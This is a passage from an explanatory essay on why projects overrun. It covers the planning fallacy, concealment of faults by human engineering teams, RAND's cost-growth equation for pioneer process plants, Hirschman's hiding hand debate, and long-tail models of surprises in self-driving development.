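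Several other tests found no benefit. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, describe the evidence as "somewhat mixed" and cite two papers from 1997 in which similar methods failed. Unpacking also seems to help less when a task has few parts or lies in the distant future. Huang (2021) randomly assigned workers on Amazon's online labour market to surveys with or without an unpacked to-do list, and unpacking did not reduce the planning fallacy. Detailed planning can even increase optimism, perhaps because a detailed plan usually describes how the task will succeed. Wiese and colleagues got better results by asking people to plan backwards from the finish. People who did this predicted later completion times in all four experiments, and their predictions were less biased in the one experiment that recorded actual times.

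A more basic difficulty with hidden subproblems is that a list can contain only the steps its author can name. A Christmas shopper knows whom she has to buy for and may just need a reminder, but a builder who doesn't know that the joists are rotten will list floorboards, plumbing and tiles, however careful he is. Rattlesnake's engineers could have added "fix whatever the prototype test turns up", but they could not have estimated how long that would take without looking at earlier chips, which is the external approach again.

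Carney (2023) reported in a conference poster that unpacking a task into steps lengthened estimates only under *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than from a lack of knowledge. If so, listing steps may help least when the problem is ignorance of the task. Carney had not yet tested whether the effect carries over to actual completion times.

### How much was there to discover?

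The computer tutorial took about an hour, yet the students finished it about a week after receiving the assignment. A student who finished a day later than predicted had probably started late or been busy with something else, rather than discovered a day of extra work. Wiese and colleagues therefore distinguish *performance time*, the time someone spends on the task, from *completion time*, when the task is done, and note that people underestimate completion time more readily. In the kitchen example, the equivalent delay would come from a builder failing to turn up rather than from finding rot.

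Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, measured performance time directly. Students had to make 200 changes to a seven-page essay so that it matched a printed version, and they could inspect both versions for two minutes before estimating. The students who began with this task predicted 15.6 minutes and took 33.8. This is better evidence for the overlooking view than the late theses, because the work took more than twice as long as predicted even though none of it was hidden.

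A week later the same students predicted 33.4 minutes for the same essay and took 30.1, so a single attempt removed the bias. Another group, which had built a toy castle in the first week, predicted 19.7 minutes for the essay and took 38.1, almost as large an error as with no practice. In a later experiment, telling students how long their first attempt had taken made no difference to the bias, so the improvement came from doing the essay itself.

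The castle was less familiar to these students than editing an essay, but they slightly overestimated how long it would take, predicting 20.5 minutes and taking 18.8. In two later experiments with a bigger castle, participants underestimated the time by about four and six minutes. Unfamiliarity alone, then, does not produce large underestimates. But the students had all the pieces and an instruction booklet. Somebody had already built the castle and written down how, which is not true of a first-of-a-kind effort. None of these experiments measured how well people estimate a job that nobody has done before. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that some large projects overrun because new technology proves more complex than its advocates expected, and chose everyday tasks to show that the fallacy does not depend on this.

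### Understating costs to win approval

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has made the best-known case that planners knowingly underestimate costs. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They concluded that the cost estimates used to decide whether to build were systematically misleading, that error could not explain this, and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying".

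Flyvbjerg describes the motive for lying in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Promoters compete for scarce funds, and a project with a low cost and high benefits on paper is more likely to win them. He writes, "Lying pays off, or at least political and economic agents believe it does." Suppose two cities each want a bridge that will cost $100 million. One asks for $100 million and the other for $70 million, and the government funds the lower request. Next time, both cities will ask for $70 million. This would explain why experience does not correct the estimates, since a promoter who got the bridge has no reason to see the low figure as a mistake. Flyvbjerg thinks holding promoters accountable for their forecasts can reduce the problem.

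Random mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost, so consistently low estimates rule out bad luck alone. They could still come from honest optimism, since Buehler's students also gave low estimates when they had no funding to win. They could also come from hidden work, which normally adds to a plan and seldom shortens it.

Selection can make the estimates for funded projects too low on average, even if the estimators are unbiased. Suppose that five rival projects will each cost $100 million, and that their honest estimators make independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the five estimates will average about $77 million, so a government that always funds the cheapest proposal will face an average overrun of about $23 million.

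A lie also requires an intention to deceive, which cost records can't show. Showing that promoters lied takes evidence of what they believed, such as a higher forecast they kept to themselves or testimony from insiders. Flyvbjerg has some testimony, including a senior consultant's account of how the practice works, but this can show that misrepresentation happens without showing how common it is.

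Flyvbjerg's later position is less absolute than the claim that error explains nothing, and easier to defend. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which he wrote with two colleagues, presents the planning fallacy and deception as two models of why such projects fail. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he expects political bias to dominate in big projects that get a lot of attention from top management, with cognitive bias probably present as well.

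### The Liar's Club

Concealment can also begin after a project has won approval. Ford and Sterman report that project team leaders at a large defence contractor held a weekly meeting that people called "the liars' club". Each leader hid that their own part was behind schedule and knew that the others were doing the same. Each hoped that somebody else would have to admit a delay first, because the whole schedule would then slip and the rest could catch up without taking any blame. A manager at a car company described the rule among engineers there as "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution." Design engineers at an electronics company delayed reporting faults just to avoid the paperwork that a design change required.

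Ford and Sterman analyse the club as a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory in which two suspects would both do better if both kept silent, but each is tempted to inform on the other. In the club, the suspects are engineering teams, and informing means telling management about another team's faults. If every team keeps quiet, the schedule stands and nobody takes the blame for now. A team that exposes another gains more, because the deadline moves and it can repair its own faults unnoticed. If every team informs, they all face management's anger. A team that would never see the others again might inform, but these teams meet every week and expect to work together on later projects, so they fear retaliation and stay silent. Cooperation is the desirable outcome in most versions of the puzzle, but here it damages the project.

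Ford and Sterman reused their simulation of Python to estimate the damage from concealment, varying the share of known faults that staff conceal. A concealed fault counts as finished work until a test exposes it. With no concealment, the simulated project took about 62 weeks and 1.34 times the planned work. With full concealment, it took 77 weeks and twice the planned work, and the errors that reached the customer rose from under 1 percent of the project's scope to 6.8 percent. These figures imply that the discovery ratio rises from about 0.25 to 0.5, although the simulated staff are no more likely to make an error on any given task.

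Even when no one concealed faults, the simulated project ran about 23 weeks late, compared with 30 for the real Python project. By fitting the model to the real delay, Ford and Sterman estimated that staff had concealed half of the faults they found. They did not measure this share directly, though their fieldwork suggested that it is often higher. If the model is right, honest rework accounts for roughly three-quarters of Python's overrun and concealment for the rest.

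An engineer can conceal a fault only after finding it, so what looks like a hidden subproblem to a manager may be something an engineer has known about for a month. Ford and Sterman recommend rewarding people who disclose problems early. They also cite Boeing's use of computer-aided design to detect aircraft systems that would occupy the same space, which makes these conflicts harder to hide.

### Estimates that win nothing

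Political pressure cannot explain low estimates that don't benefit the planner. Students don't compete for a thesis by promising the earliest finish, and Buehler and colleagues point out that a student who submits months late may lose job opportunities. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the planning fallacy is frequent even when planners are penalized for underestimating. A builder may quote too little for a kitchen to win the job, but that motive can't explain why he also underestimates the time he needs to fix his own roof.

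However, the students gave their predictions to researchers, so the estimates were not strictly private. In LessWrong's discussion *planning fallacy*, one reader asked whether any study had let students seal their forecasts in an envelope to remove social pressure. The discussion also includes Wikipedia's summary of an experiment in which anonymous forecasts showed no optimistic bias. This evidence is third-hand, but if it is correct, the wish to look good matters more than Buehler's check suggested. In a 2005 study that the British Psychological Society summarised, people who estimated in groups thought more positively about the task, possibly in part because they wanted to seem positive to their teammates.

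Planners may also have an incentive to mislead themselves. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate how long a task will take because they enjoy expecting it to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model fits existing experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them for speed increased it.

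### What each explanation predicts

| | Nobody could have foreseen the work | Planners overlooked it | Insiders concealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel tasks | Small overruns on familiar tasks, large ones on novel tasks | Overruns on both, even when all the work is in plain sight | Overruns wherever a low figure pays; novelty makes the figure harder to check |
| Private and public estimates | Equally low | Both low, though an audience may add some optimism | Realistic in private, low in public |
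| Listing the steps | Little change, because nobody can name the missing steps yet | Longer and less biased estimates | No change in what insiders believe; the public figure rises only if an outsider can check the list |
| Experience | Overruns shrink quickly when a team repeats the same task | Overruns persist unless planners apply past results to the new task | Little improvement, and insiders may get better at concealing |

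Some results fit more than one explanation. Thomas and König's students overlooked work that was in front of them, but they also improved after a single attempt, as would happen if doing the task taught them something that inspecting it had not. The mixed results on listing steps could mean that planners could not yet name the missing steps, or only that the lists drew attention to the wrong ones.

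Large first-of-a-kind projects are even harder to interpret because they are usually also public and politically valuable. Separating the explanations requires knowing how new each project's technology was and how much its estimators had found out when they gave their figures. RAND, an American research organisation, collected such data on industrial plants.

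## Whether the amount of hidden work can be forecast: first-of-a-kind plants

Unlike the kitchen builder, a company building the first plant of its kind has no similar jobs to consult. But other companies have built first-of-a-kind plants. If the ones that went furthest over budget had something in common that was visible at the start, the company can base its forecast on that instead.

RAND looked for such a pattern on behalf of the US Department of Energy, which was preparing to subsidise plants that make liquid fuel from sources such as coal and shale. Too few of those plants existed to study, so Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, analysed 44 comparable plants that chemical, oil and minerals companies had built in North America over about fifteen years. Thirty-four firms supplied about 400 items of data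 on each plant. Most of the plants used technology new to commercial production, and a few standard designs served as a baseline.

### How far the estimates fell short

Firms estimate the cost of a plant several times as they learn more about it. They make a rough estimate during research and a better one after project definition, when they work out the site, the layout and the main equipment. They make further estimates as engineers complete the detailed design. The researchers had enough information to compare 106 of these estimates, from 40 of the plants, with the final costs.

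They first adjusted for causes that an estimator could not reasonably have predicted, such as unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. They also corrected nine estimates for scope changes, meaning optional changes to a plant's capacity or products. If engineers had to alter the design to make the plant work, the cost stayed in the comparison. By the same distinction, the couple's underfloor heating was a scope change and the repair of their rotten joists was not.

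| When the firm made the estimate | Error that planners usually expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research | ±40% | 49% | 7 |
| Before project definition was complete | ±30% | 62% | 18 |
| After project definition | ±20% | 78% | 30 |
| With engineering at least 30 percent complete | ±10% | 83% | 27 |
| With engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 93% | 24 |

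The average estimate was too low at every stage, though planners had expected overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. Research-stage estimates averaged 49 percent of the final cost, so a plant with an average estimate cost about twice what the firm had expected. Individual estimates ranged from under 20 percent of the final cost to about 10 percent above it.

Without the corrections, the average estimate fell about 27 percent short of the final cost. External causes, including scope changes, together explained only about a quarter of that gap. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the new environmental and safety rules of the 1970s to be a major cause. The rules did make plants more expensive, but estimators had mostly allowed for them.

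Merrow and colleagues attributed the rest to the information available at the time. Early on, especially for a pioneer plant, an estimator cannot price many of the cost elements because "they simply do not yet exist." The estimator works from the designers' drawings, and the designers have not yet met the problems that will require more equipment.

### Impurity build-up

Of the technical difficulties that firms reported, the build-up of impurities and the corrosion that often comes with it stood out in first-of-a-kind plants. Many chemical processes convert only part of the raw material on each pass through the reactor, so the plant separates out the product and recycles the rest. Any trace substance that does not leave with the product is recycled too, and more of it forms on every pass.

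Suppose each pass adds one gram of an impurity, and the plant bleeds off 2 percent of the circulating impurity each time. The impurity builds up from one gram after the first pass to about nine after ten passes, and eventually to about fifty. A chemist who runs the reaction once in a laboratory will measure one gram and may reasonably ignore it. At fifty times that level, the same substance may corrode pipes or ruin the catalyst. The firm then has to add a unit to clean the stream, buy vessels of a more expensive alloy, or build storage tanks so the rest of the plant can keep running during repairs.

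As with the xenon in the B Reactor, a short or small test can miss the problem, which can look obvious once someone has found it. Merrow and colleagues list things people say afterwards, including "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete" and a remark that somebody had identified the troublesome substance in 1963. They thought that such hindsight was misleading and that a highly innovative project that runs smoothly always owes something to luck. Someone who blames the planners could reply that the 1963 finding was available. Both views can be right, because a planner who does not yet know which substance matters has thousands of old findings to search.

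### An equation for the shortfall

Merrow and colleagues modeled the ratio of a plant's estimated cost to its actual cost, and did not try to predict which problems the plant would meet. A perfect estimate has a ratio of 1, and an estimate of half the true cost has a ratio of 0.5. They used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights on several factors that best reproduce the recorded ratios.

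The equation has five factors:

- **New technology** is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology not yet in commercial use.
- **Impurity difficulty** is the firm's own rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble impurities caused during development.
- **Complexity** is the number of linked process steps.
- **Inclusiveness** is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covered, namely land, initial stocks of parts and materials, and the cost of staff before opening.
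- **Definition** runs from 2, for a project with completed engineering and a thoroughly studied site, to 8, for one with almost no engineering and no site information.

Each step toward poorer definition on the scale reduces the ratio by about 4 percentage points if engineers have already demonstrated the process at or near commercial scale, and by more than 6 points if the process is still in research.

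Here are the results for two invented plants. One uses proven technology and the other is novel and still in research.

| Factor | Weight | Proven plant | Effect on ratio | Novel plant | Effect on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 1.122 | | 1.122 |
| New technology (%) | −0.00297 | 0 | 0 | 60 | −0.178 |
| Impurity difficulty | −0.02125 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.085 |
| Complexity | −0.01137 | 4 | −0.045 | 8 | −0.091 |
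| Inclusiveness (%) | +0.00111 | 50 | +0.056 | 30 | +0.033 |
| Definition | −0.04011 if proven, −0.06361 if in research | 3 | −0.120 | 6 | −0.382 |
| **Estimated cost ÷ actual cost** | | | **1.01** | | **0.42** |

(With three items on the checklist, a real estimate can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100 for inclusiveness. The values here are round numbers for illustration.)

If the firm estimates each plant at $100 million, the proven one should cost about $99 million and the novel one about $238 million, or 2.4 times the estimate. If hidden work accounted for the whole overrun, the novel plant's discovery ratio would be 0.58, the same as the Rattlesnake chip's.

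The managers of the novel plant can make this forecast without knowing what will go wrong. They can't name the clean-up unit they will have to add, but they know that 60 percent of their budget goes on untried technology, that the plant has eight steps and that they have barely studied the site. In the RAND data, plants like this tended to have large shortfalls, whatever the particular trouble turned out to be. This is the external approach that Kahneman and Tversky recommended, except that the planner compares the plant with others that were similarly new and ill-defined, even if they made something else.

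The equation also gives some evidence on whether planners could have found the missing work beforehand. Suppose the firm in the second example had finished its research and fully defined the project before making an estimate. Its definition score would be 2, the smaller weight would apply, and the ratio would rise from 0.42 to 0.72. The plant would still cost about 1.4 times the estimate, but roughly half of the original shortfall would be gone. A careful planner could have found some of that half by surveying the soil and checking local regulations, which supports the view that planners overlook things. Some of it could be found only by doing the research, which is part of the project itself. The remaining shortfall comes mostly from new technology, complexity and impurities, and better planning would not remove it.

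### Problems that surfaced after construction

Some hidden work never appears in the construction budget because nobody finds it until the plant is running. Planners usually assume that a plant will produce 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity. The 43 plants with production records averaged 72 percent in the second six months after start-up. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 percent, and the 34 with at least one new step averaged 66 percent.

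Merrow and colleagues could predict these results too. Each new step reduced output by nearly 10 percentage points of design capacity, and plants that mainly handled solids lost a further 18 points. Output was also lower if waste handling had been troublesome during development, or if the engineers had little data from earlier plants for their *heat and mass balances*, the equations for how much energy and material flow into and out of each step. Engineers use these equations to choose the size of the equipment. If the first of ten steps is new, they have to guess what it will deliver to the other nine, and a wrong guess can make the equipment for every later step the wrong size, even if those steps are familiar.

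Both equations treat a technology as new until somebody has used it commercially, even if it has worked in a pilot plant. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the kind of pilot facility a firm built and the accuracy of its estimates, though gaps in the data limited the comparison. Royce's advice to build a pilot first may still be sound for software, but these results suggest that a pilot for a chemical plant has to be close to full size to reveal much.

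### How much to trust the equation

The cost equation accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the ratio (R² = 0.83). It came within 5 percentage points of the true ratio for 47 percent of the estimates and within 15 points for 94 percent. However, the researchers measured this accuracy on the same estimates they had used to choose the weights. A formula almost always fits the data behind it better than new data, because some of the fit comes from chance features of the sample. The 106 estimates also came from only 40 plants, so the sample contains fewer than 106 independent cases.

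The researchers had many variables to choose from, which adds to this risk. For example, the three items that make up inclusiveness came from a checklist of more than twenty, and none of the others helped. The researchers suspected that the three items only indicate how detailed an estimate is. The two main factors deserve more confidence because the researchers had predicted, before analysing the plants, that new technology and poor definition would matter most. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, had found both among the main sources of error in estimates for weapons programmes, large public works and energy plants.

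The impurity rating is harder to defend as a forecasting tool. The question asked firms how far various difficulties "were a source of design and development problems", and they answered it after the plant was finished. An engineer who remembers an expensive clean-up unit will naturally give impurities a 4 or a 5. At the time of the estimate, the same engineer might have given them a 1. Merrow and colleagues maintained that firms could measure all their factors early, but for this one they had only hindsight. Fortunately, the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the novel plant had scored 0 for impurities, its ratio would be 0.50, so it would still cost twice the estimate. (Refitting the equation without the rating would change the other weights as well.)

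The sample also contains only plants that firms finished. In the first phase of the research, the RAND group examined ten energy projects whose cost estimates had all risen sharply, and firms had built only four of them. If firms tend to abandon the projects whose costs climb fastest, the worst cases are missing from the 40 plants, and the equation will be too optimistic for a project that has not yet begun. Firms also chose which plants to submit, although RAND had asked them not to choose a plant just because it had gone over budget.

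The study's cost analysis leaves out estimates that were reduced after managers rejected the originals as too high. Estimators usually made these reductions by cutting the allowance for surprises and assuming that things would go well. The reduced estimates were routinely even less accurate than the originals, which had usually been too low already. Leaving them out makes the remaining data better evidence about honest error, but it limits what the study can show about concealment, and the study can show little about how often pressure from above makes estimates worse.

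Merrow and colleagues warned readers not to treat their weights as exact for other plants and advised firms to fit similar equations to their own records. Even on the original sample, the typical error was about 0.08. For the novel plant, a ratio 0.08 higher or lower means a final cost from 2 to 3 times the estimate. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but it is enough to show that $100 million is too low.

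Few firms had worked this out for themselves. The researchers found no improvement in estimating over the dozen or so years their data covered, and gave several reasons. Most of a company's plants are fairly standard, so its average experience is better than its experience with pioneer plants. Many companies kept no usable records. After a bad project, investigators would identify the immediate cause and conclude that it wouldn't happen again. They were often right about the cause, but something similar would go wrong on the next project. Buehler's students had explained away their own late work in the same way.

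### Evidence from later plants

RAND published a manual for applying the equations, Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983), which explains how to gather the inputs for a proposed plant and estimate its probable cost growth and performance. The best test of the equations would be to make these forecasts before plants are built and compare them with what happens. Accurate forecasts would answer most of the objections above, because the forecasters could not have known the outcomes.

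Merrow and colleagues also expected a second plant to go better than the first, especially in its performance, but only if the firm waits until the first plant is running, passes on what it has learned, and avoids "improvements" that add new uncertainties. Innovative process plants typically need four or five years to fix their basic performance problems, according to Hess's *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (1985). A company that orders its second plant a year after opening the first will therefore repeat some mistakes that it has not yet discovered.

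In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues used five decades of US cost data and found that later nuclear plants had been more expensive than first-of-a-kind ones. More than half of the cost increase they analysed came from factors outside the standardised reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers on site, so proven hardware is not enough to make a plant cheap. The study does not directly test RAND's equation, which predicts how far a plant's cost will exceed its estimate, not whether costs will rise from one plant to the next. But US nuclear projects have also repeatedly exceeded their projected costs, and an equation based mainly on new process technology could easily underestimate the overrun on a project whose main problem is site management. RAND had also collected data on project management, but found no relationship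 strong enough to use.

### The hiding hand

If managers learn from a good forecast that their novel plant will probably cost 2.4 times their estimate, they may cancel it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that this would sometimes be a mistake, because people who can foresee a project's difficulties may still be unable to foresee how they will solve them.

*The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Its planners had counted on nearby bamboo forests, which came to supply about 85 percent of its raw material. After the mill had run for several years, the bamboo flowered, which it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. People knew that flowering killed the plant, but not that the dead bamboo would fall apart on its way down the river, making it useless for pulp. New shoots would take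 years to reach a usable size.

The mill imported pulp to keep going. Its managers then organised the collection of bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber, and began testing fast-growing species that might partly replace the bamboo. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied and more reliable supply than its planners had intended.

Hirschman concluded from cases like this that people underestimate how well they will cope with trouble, because their creativity always comes as a surprise and they can't count on it. If they also saw all the trouble coming, they would refuse many projects that they could complete, so it is useful that they underestimate the trouble by about as much. He called the mechanism that hides the trouble the Hiding Hand, and wrote that "these two offsetting underestimates" trick people into attempting things that they can do but would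 not otherwise dare to try.

Hirschman also argued that difficulties should not show up too early, because people fight harder for a project once they have put money and reputation into it. He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble in their early years. The authorities abandoned a groundnut-growing scheme after only a few years. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda survived because the electricity board built transmission lines to find customers elsewhere when local demand failed to appear. Hirschman acknowledged that survival did not prove the original investment wise, and that long projects can tempt people to keep spending money on a failing effort.

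On this view, hidden subproblems are partly beneficial, and a planner who exposes them in advance may do harm. The RAND study instead recommends learning as much as possible before committing money.

### Testing the hiding hand

Hirschman had studied only eleven projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested his idea on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. They reasoned that if unexpected ingenuity usually makes up for unexpected difficulty, benefits should exceed their estimates by more than costs exceed theirs. They measured costs by construction spending and benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a new railway.

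On average, costs came in 39 percent above the estimate and benefits 10 percent below. In 22 percent of the 327 projects with both figures, benefits exceeded their estimate by more than costs did, as Hirschman's principle would predict. One was the Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark, which cost 45 percent more than planned but had 90 percent more use. In the other 78 percent, benefits did not exceed their estimate by more than costs did. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein attributed these cases to a harmful counterpart of Hirschman's principle, the Malevolent Hiding Hand, which hides both the obstacles and people's inability to overcome them. They regarded it as the planning fallacy on a larger scale.

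The averages are strong evidence against relying on ingenuity to rescue a project. The 78 percent figure is weaker evidence, because the test compares errors in the estimates and does not measure whether a project was worthwhile. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost $100 million and bring in $200 million, but it costs $140 million and brings in $190 million. The test counts it as malevolent, although it brings in $50 million more than it cost. A project that meets both its estimates exactly also counts as malevolent, even though it had no hidden trouble. The test also cannot show whether accurate figures would have led planners to reject a good project, which is the only case in which ignorance helps.

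In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg (2016) published a similar test in *World Development* and concluded that ignorance is bad because it leads people to start projects they should not have started. Three scholars replied in the same journal. In *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, Lepenies (2018) argued that a large statistical comparison was the wrong way to judge an idea drawn from close study of individual cases. In *The Hiding Hand*, Room (2018) accepted that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but thought much of his approach still valuable.

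Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man. He objected that Flyvbjerg's test left out a project's lifetime costs and benefits, its unintended effects, and the problem-solving that interested Hirschman. Among 161 projects with World Bank funding, he found the Hiding Hand more common than the planning fallacy.

In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) agreed that the Hiding Hand exists and occurs in about a fifth of projects, but insisted that Hirschman had called it typical. He criticised Ika's data because they came from project supervisors, who rated projects from memory on a seven-point scale. Ika counted scores of 4 to 7 as success and 1 to 3 as failure, so supervisors answering at random would have reported success 57 percent of the time. Ika's figures also give little support to the claim that the Hiding Hand is typical.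 According to Flyvbjerg, Ika found the planning fallacy in 3 percent of the projects and the Hiding Hand in four times as many, or about 12 percent, so most of the projects showed neither.

Flyvbjerg also doubted that wider benefits could close the gap. He cited a review of transport projects that found such benefits, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 percent. Even if planners had foreseen none of them, an extra 20 percent would raise average benefits from 90 to 108 percent of the estimate, while costs average 139 percent of theirs.

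Part of the quarrel is over wording. Flyvbjerg rests his case on a sentence in Hirschman's book, *Development Projects Observed*, which says that people "typically" take on new tasks because they wrongly think them easy. In the essay, Hirschman wrote that people "are apt to" do this, and that they "sometimes even succeed" against the difficulties they meet. Both versions are about why people start projects, not how often the projects succeed, though Hirschman's talk of a "general principle of action" invited the second reading. The paper mill weakens Hirschman's case. Flyvbjerg points out that even Ika described it as "a disastrous development failure" in the end.

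*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) comes closest to measuring whole-life benefits. It compares the economic value that planners had forecast for 43 dams with the value calculated after completion. It classes 14 of the dams (33 percent) as benevolent and 9 (21 percent) as malevolent, with gains of $11.3 billion from the benevolent ones and losses of $2.3 billion from the malevolent ones. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had found 18 percent and 82 percent for dams, so the choice of measure changes the answer a great deal. But the numbers of dams in the 2023 study are small, and 14 otherwise suitable dams were left out for lack of data. All the dams had also passed the World Bank's checks before construction, which may have removed the worst proposals.

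The evidence therefore suggests that unexpected solutions rescue some projects, but too few for a planner to count on. Hirschman assumed that people who knew the true difficulties would refuse to start, but no one in this dispute has shown that, and some of the companies that RAND studied knew roughly what to expect and built pioneer plants anyway. They required a forecast return of 25 to 40 percent a year after tax before approving unproven technology, which left room for costs to rise and output to fall short. Merrow and colleagues recognised that the costs of going first could still deter firms from building something that would benefit the public. In such cases they saw a strong argument for the government to pay part of the cost of the first plant, which gets it built without anyone having to underestimate its difficulties.

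## Whether the supply of new obstacles runs out: the long tail in autonomous driving

A pioneer plant does much the same thing every day with the same equipment, so once engineers have fixed its early faults, they can hope they have met most of its problems. Developers of driverless cars have less reason to hope so, because their cars share the road with people who drop furniture, direct traffic by hand and drive into floods, and nobody can list in advance everything a car will meet. Whether they ever run out of new problems depends on how many kinds of incident there are and how much the rare kinds add up to.

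### Short lists and long tails

Suppose every difficult incident on the road belongs to one of 100 equally common kinds, and a car handles any kind correctly once its developers have seen it. The chance that a particular kind has not yet appeared after *n* incidents is 0.99ⁿ. Because the kinds are equally common, this is also the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. It is 37 percent after 100 incidents and about 0.7 percent after 500, so under these assumptions developers can expect to finish.

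Now suppose that the incidents have a *long tail*, meaning that many kinds of incident are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the total. In a simple model, the second most common kind happens a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on without end. The most common kind then accounts for 61 percent of incidents and the hundredth for about 0.006 percent. After *n* incidents, the chance that the next is of a new kind is roughly 0.69/√*n*, so ten times as much experience cuts the chance only to about a third.

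| Incidents so far | Chance that the next is new: 100 equally common kinds | Chance that the next is new: long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | Effectively zero | 0.2% |

After 100 incidents, developers facing the long tail see far fewer surprises than those with the short list, because a few common kinds make up most of their incidents. They could easily conclude that they are closer to finishing. By 500 incidents, however, they see more surprises than the developers with the short list.

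The number of surprises per year can increase even as each incident becomes less likely to be one, because a successful fleet grows and meets more incidents. In the long-tail model, a fleet that has 1,000 incidents in its first year encounters about 43 different kinds. If it has 9,000 in its second year, it encounters more than 90 new kinds.

The threefold figure is specific to this model. The chance falls more slowly if the rare kinds are more common than the model assumes, and faster if they are less common. Real lists may also be finite, though a fleet that has met a thousand kinds out of a million would keep finding new ones much as if the list were endless. The model also assumes that all the kinds exist from the start and that experience only uncovers them, whereas the discovery ratio describes tasks that create further tasks.

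### Estimating how much is still unseen

Developers do not know how common each unseen kind of incident is, but they can use their own records to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If a fleet has logged 1,000 incidents, and 60 kinds appear only once, the next incident has an estimated 6 percent chance of being of a new kind.

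This works because comparing one incident with the other 999 in the log shows whether it would have been new had it come last. It would have been new only if none of the others is of its kind, meaning its kind appears once in the whole log. Repeating the check for every incident finds 60 such incidents in 1,000.

The estimate doesn't require guessing the total number of kinds, but it assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture as past ones. That assumption fails if the fleet expands to a snowy city, starts using freeways, or gets a software update that changes how the cars behave. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the log. If they file a fallen sofa and a fallen mattress as separate kinds instead of filing both as debris, they will have more kinds with a single entry, and so a higher estimate. The estimate measures how unfamiliar future incidents will be, not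 how dangerous.

### Forecasts of driverless cars

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure that this did not happen. The project became the company Waymo in 2016 and opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, about a year after Urmson's date, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

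Waymo and Jaguar announced in March 2018 that they would build up to 20,000 cars for Waymo's ride service in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and these appear to have been its whole US fleet. They were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. That is about a fourteenth of the rate projected in 2018.

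Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the boldest forecast of the three. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024.

These forecasts are a biased sample, since people remember the ones that failed. Some had obvious commercial uses, which fits the view that developers understate difficulties to win support, but people with nothing to sell made the same mistake. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described his own mistake in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's project took him on a drive around Palo Alto. The drive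 was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He now says self-driving is still not finished, and dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself.

### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the delay to what he calls a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. He holds that every extra nine takes the same amount of work, although each removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. In 10,000 attempts, the second nine cuts failures from 1,000 to 100, and the third cuts them from 100 to 10. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. This was a loose recollection, and he did not define what counts as an attempt.

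On this account, a passenger learns very little from one perfect ride. A car with one nine gives a perfect ride nine times in ten, and a car with five nines gives one almost every time. If a product needs five nines, four-fifths of the work remains on the first car, but most passengers could not tell the two apart after one ride. Karpathy said the experience had left him "very unimpressed by demos".

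He does not think every product has to go through the whole march. The gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does the most harm, as on the road or in software that holds people's personal records. Someone writing a program for fun can stop after one or two nines.

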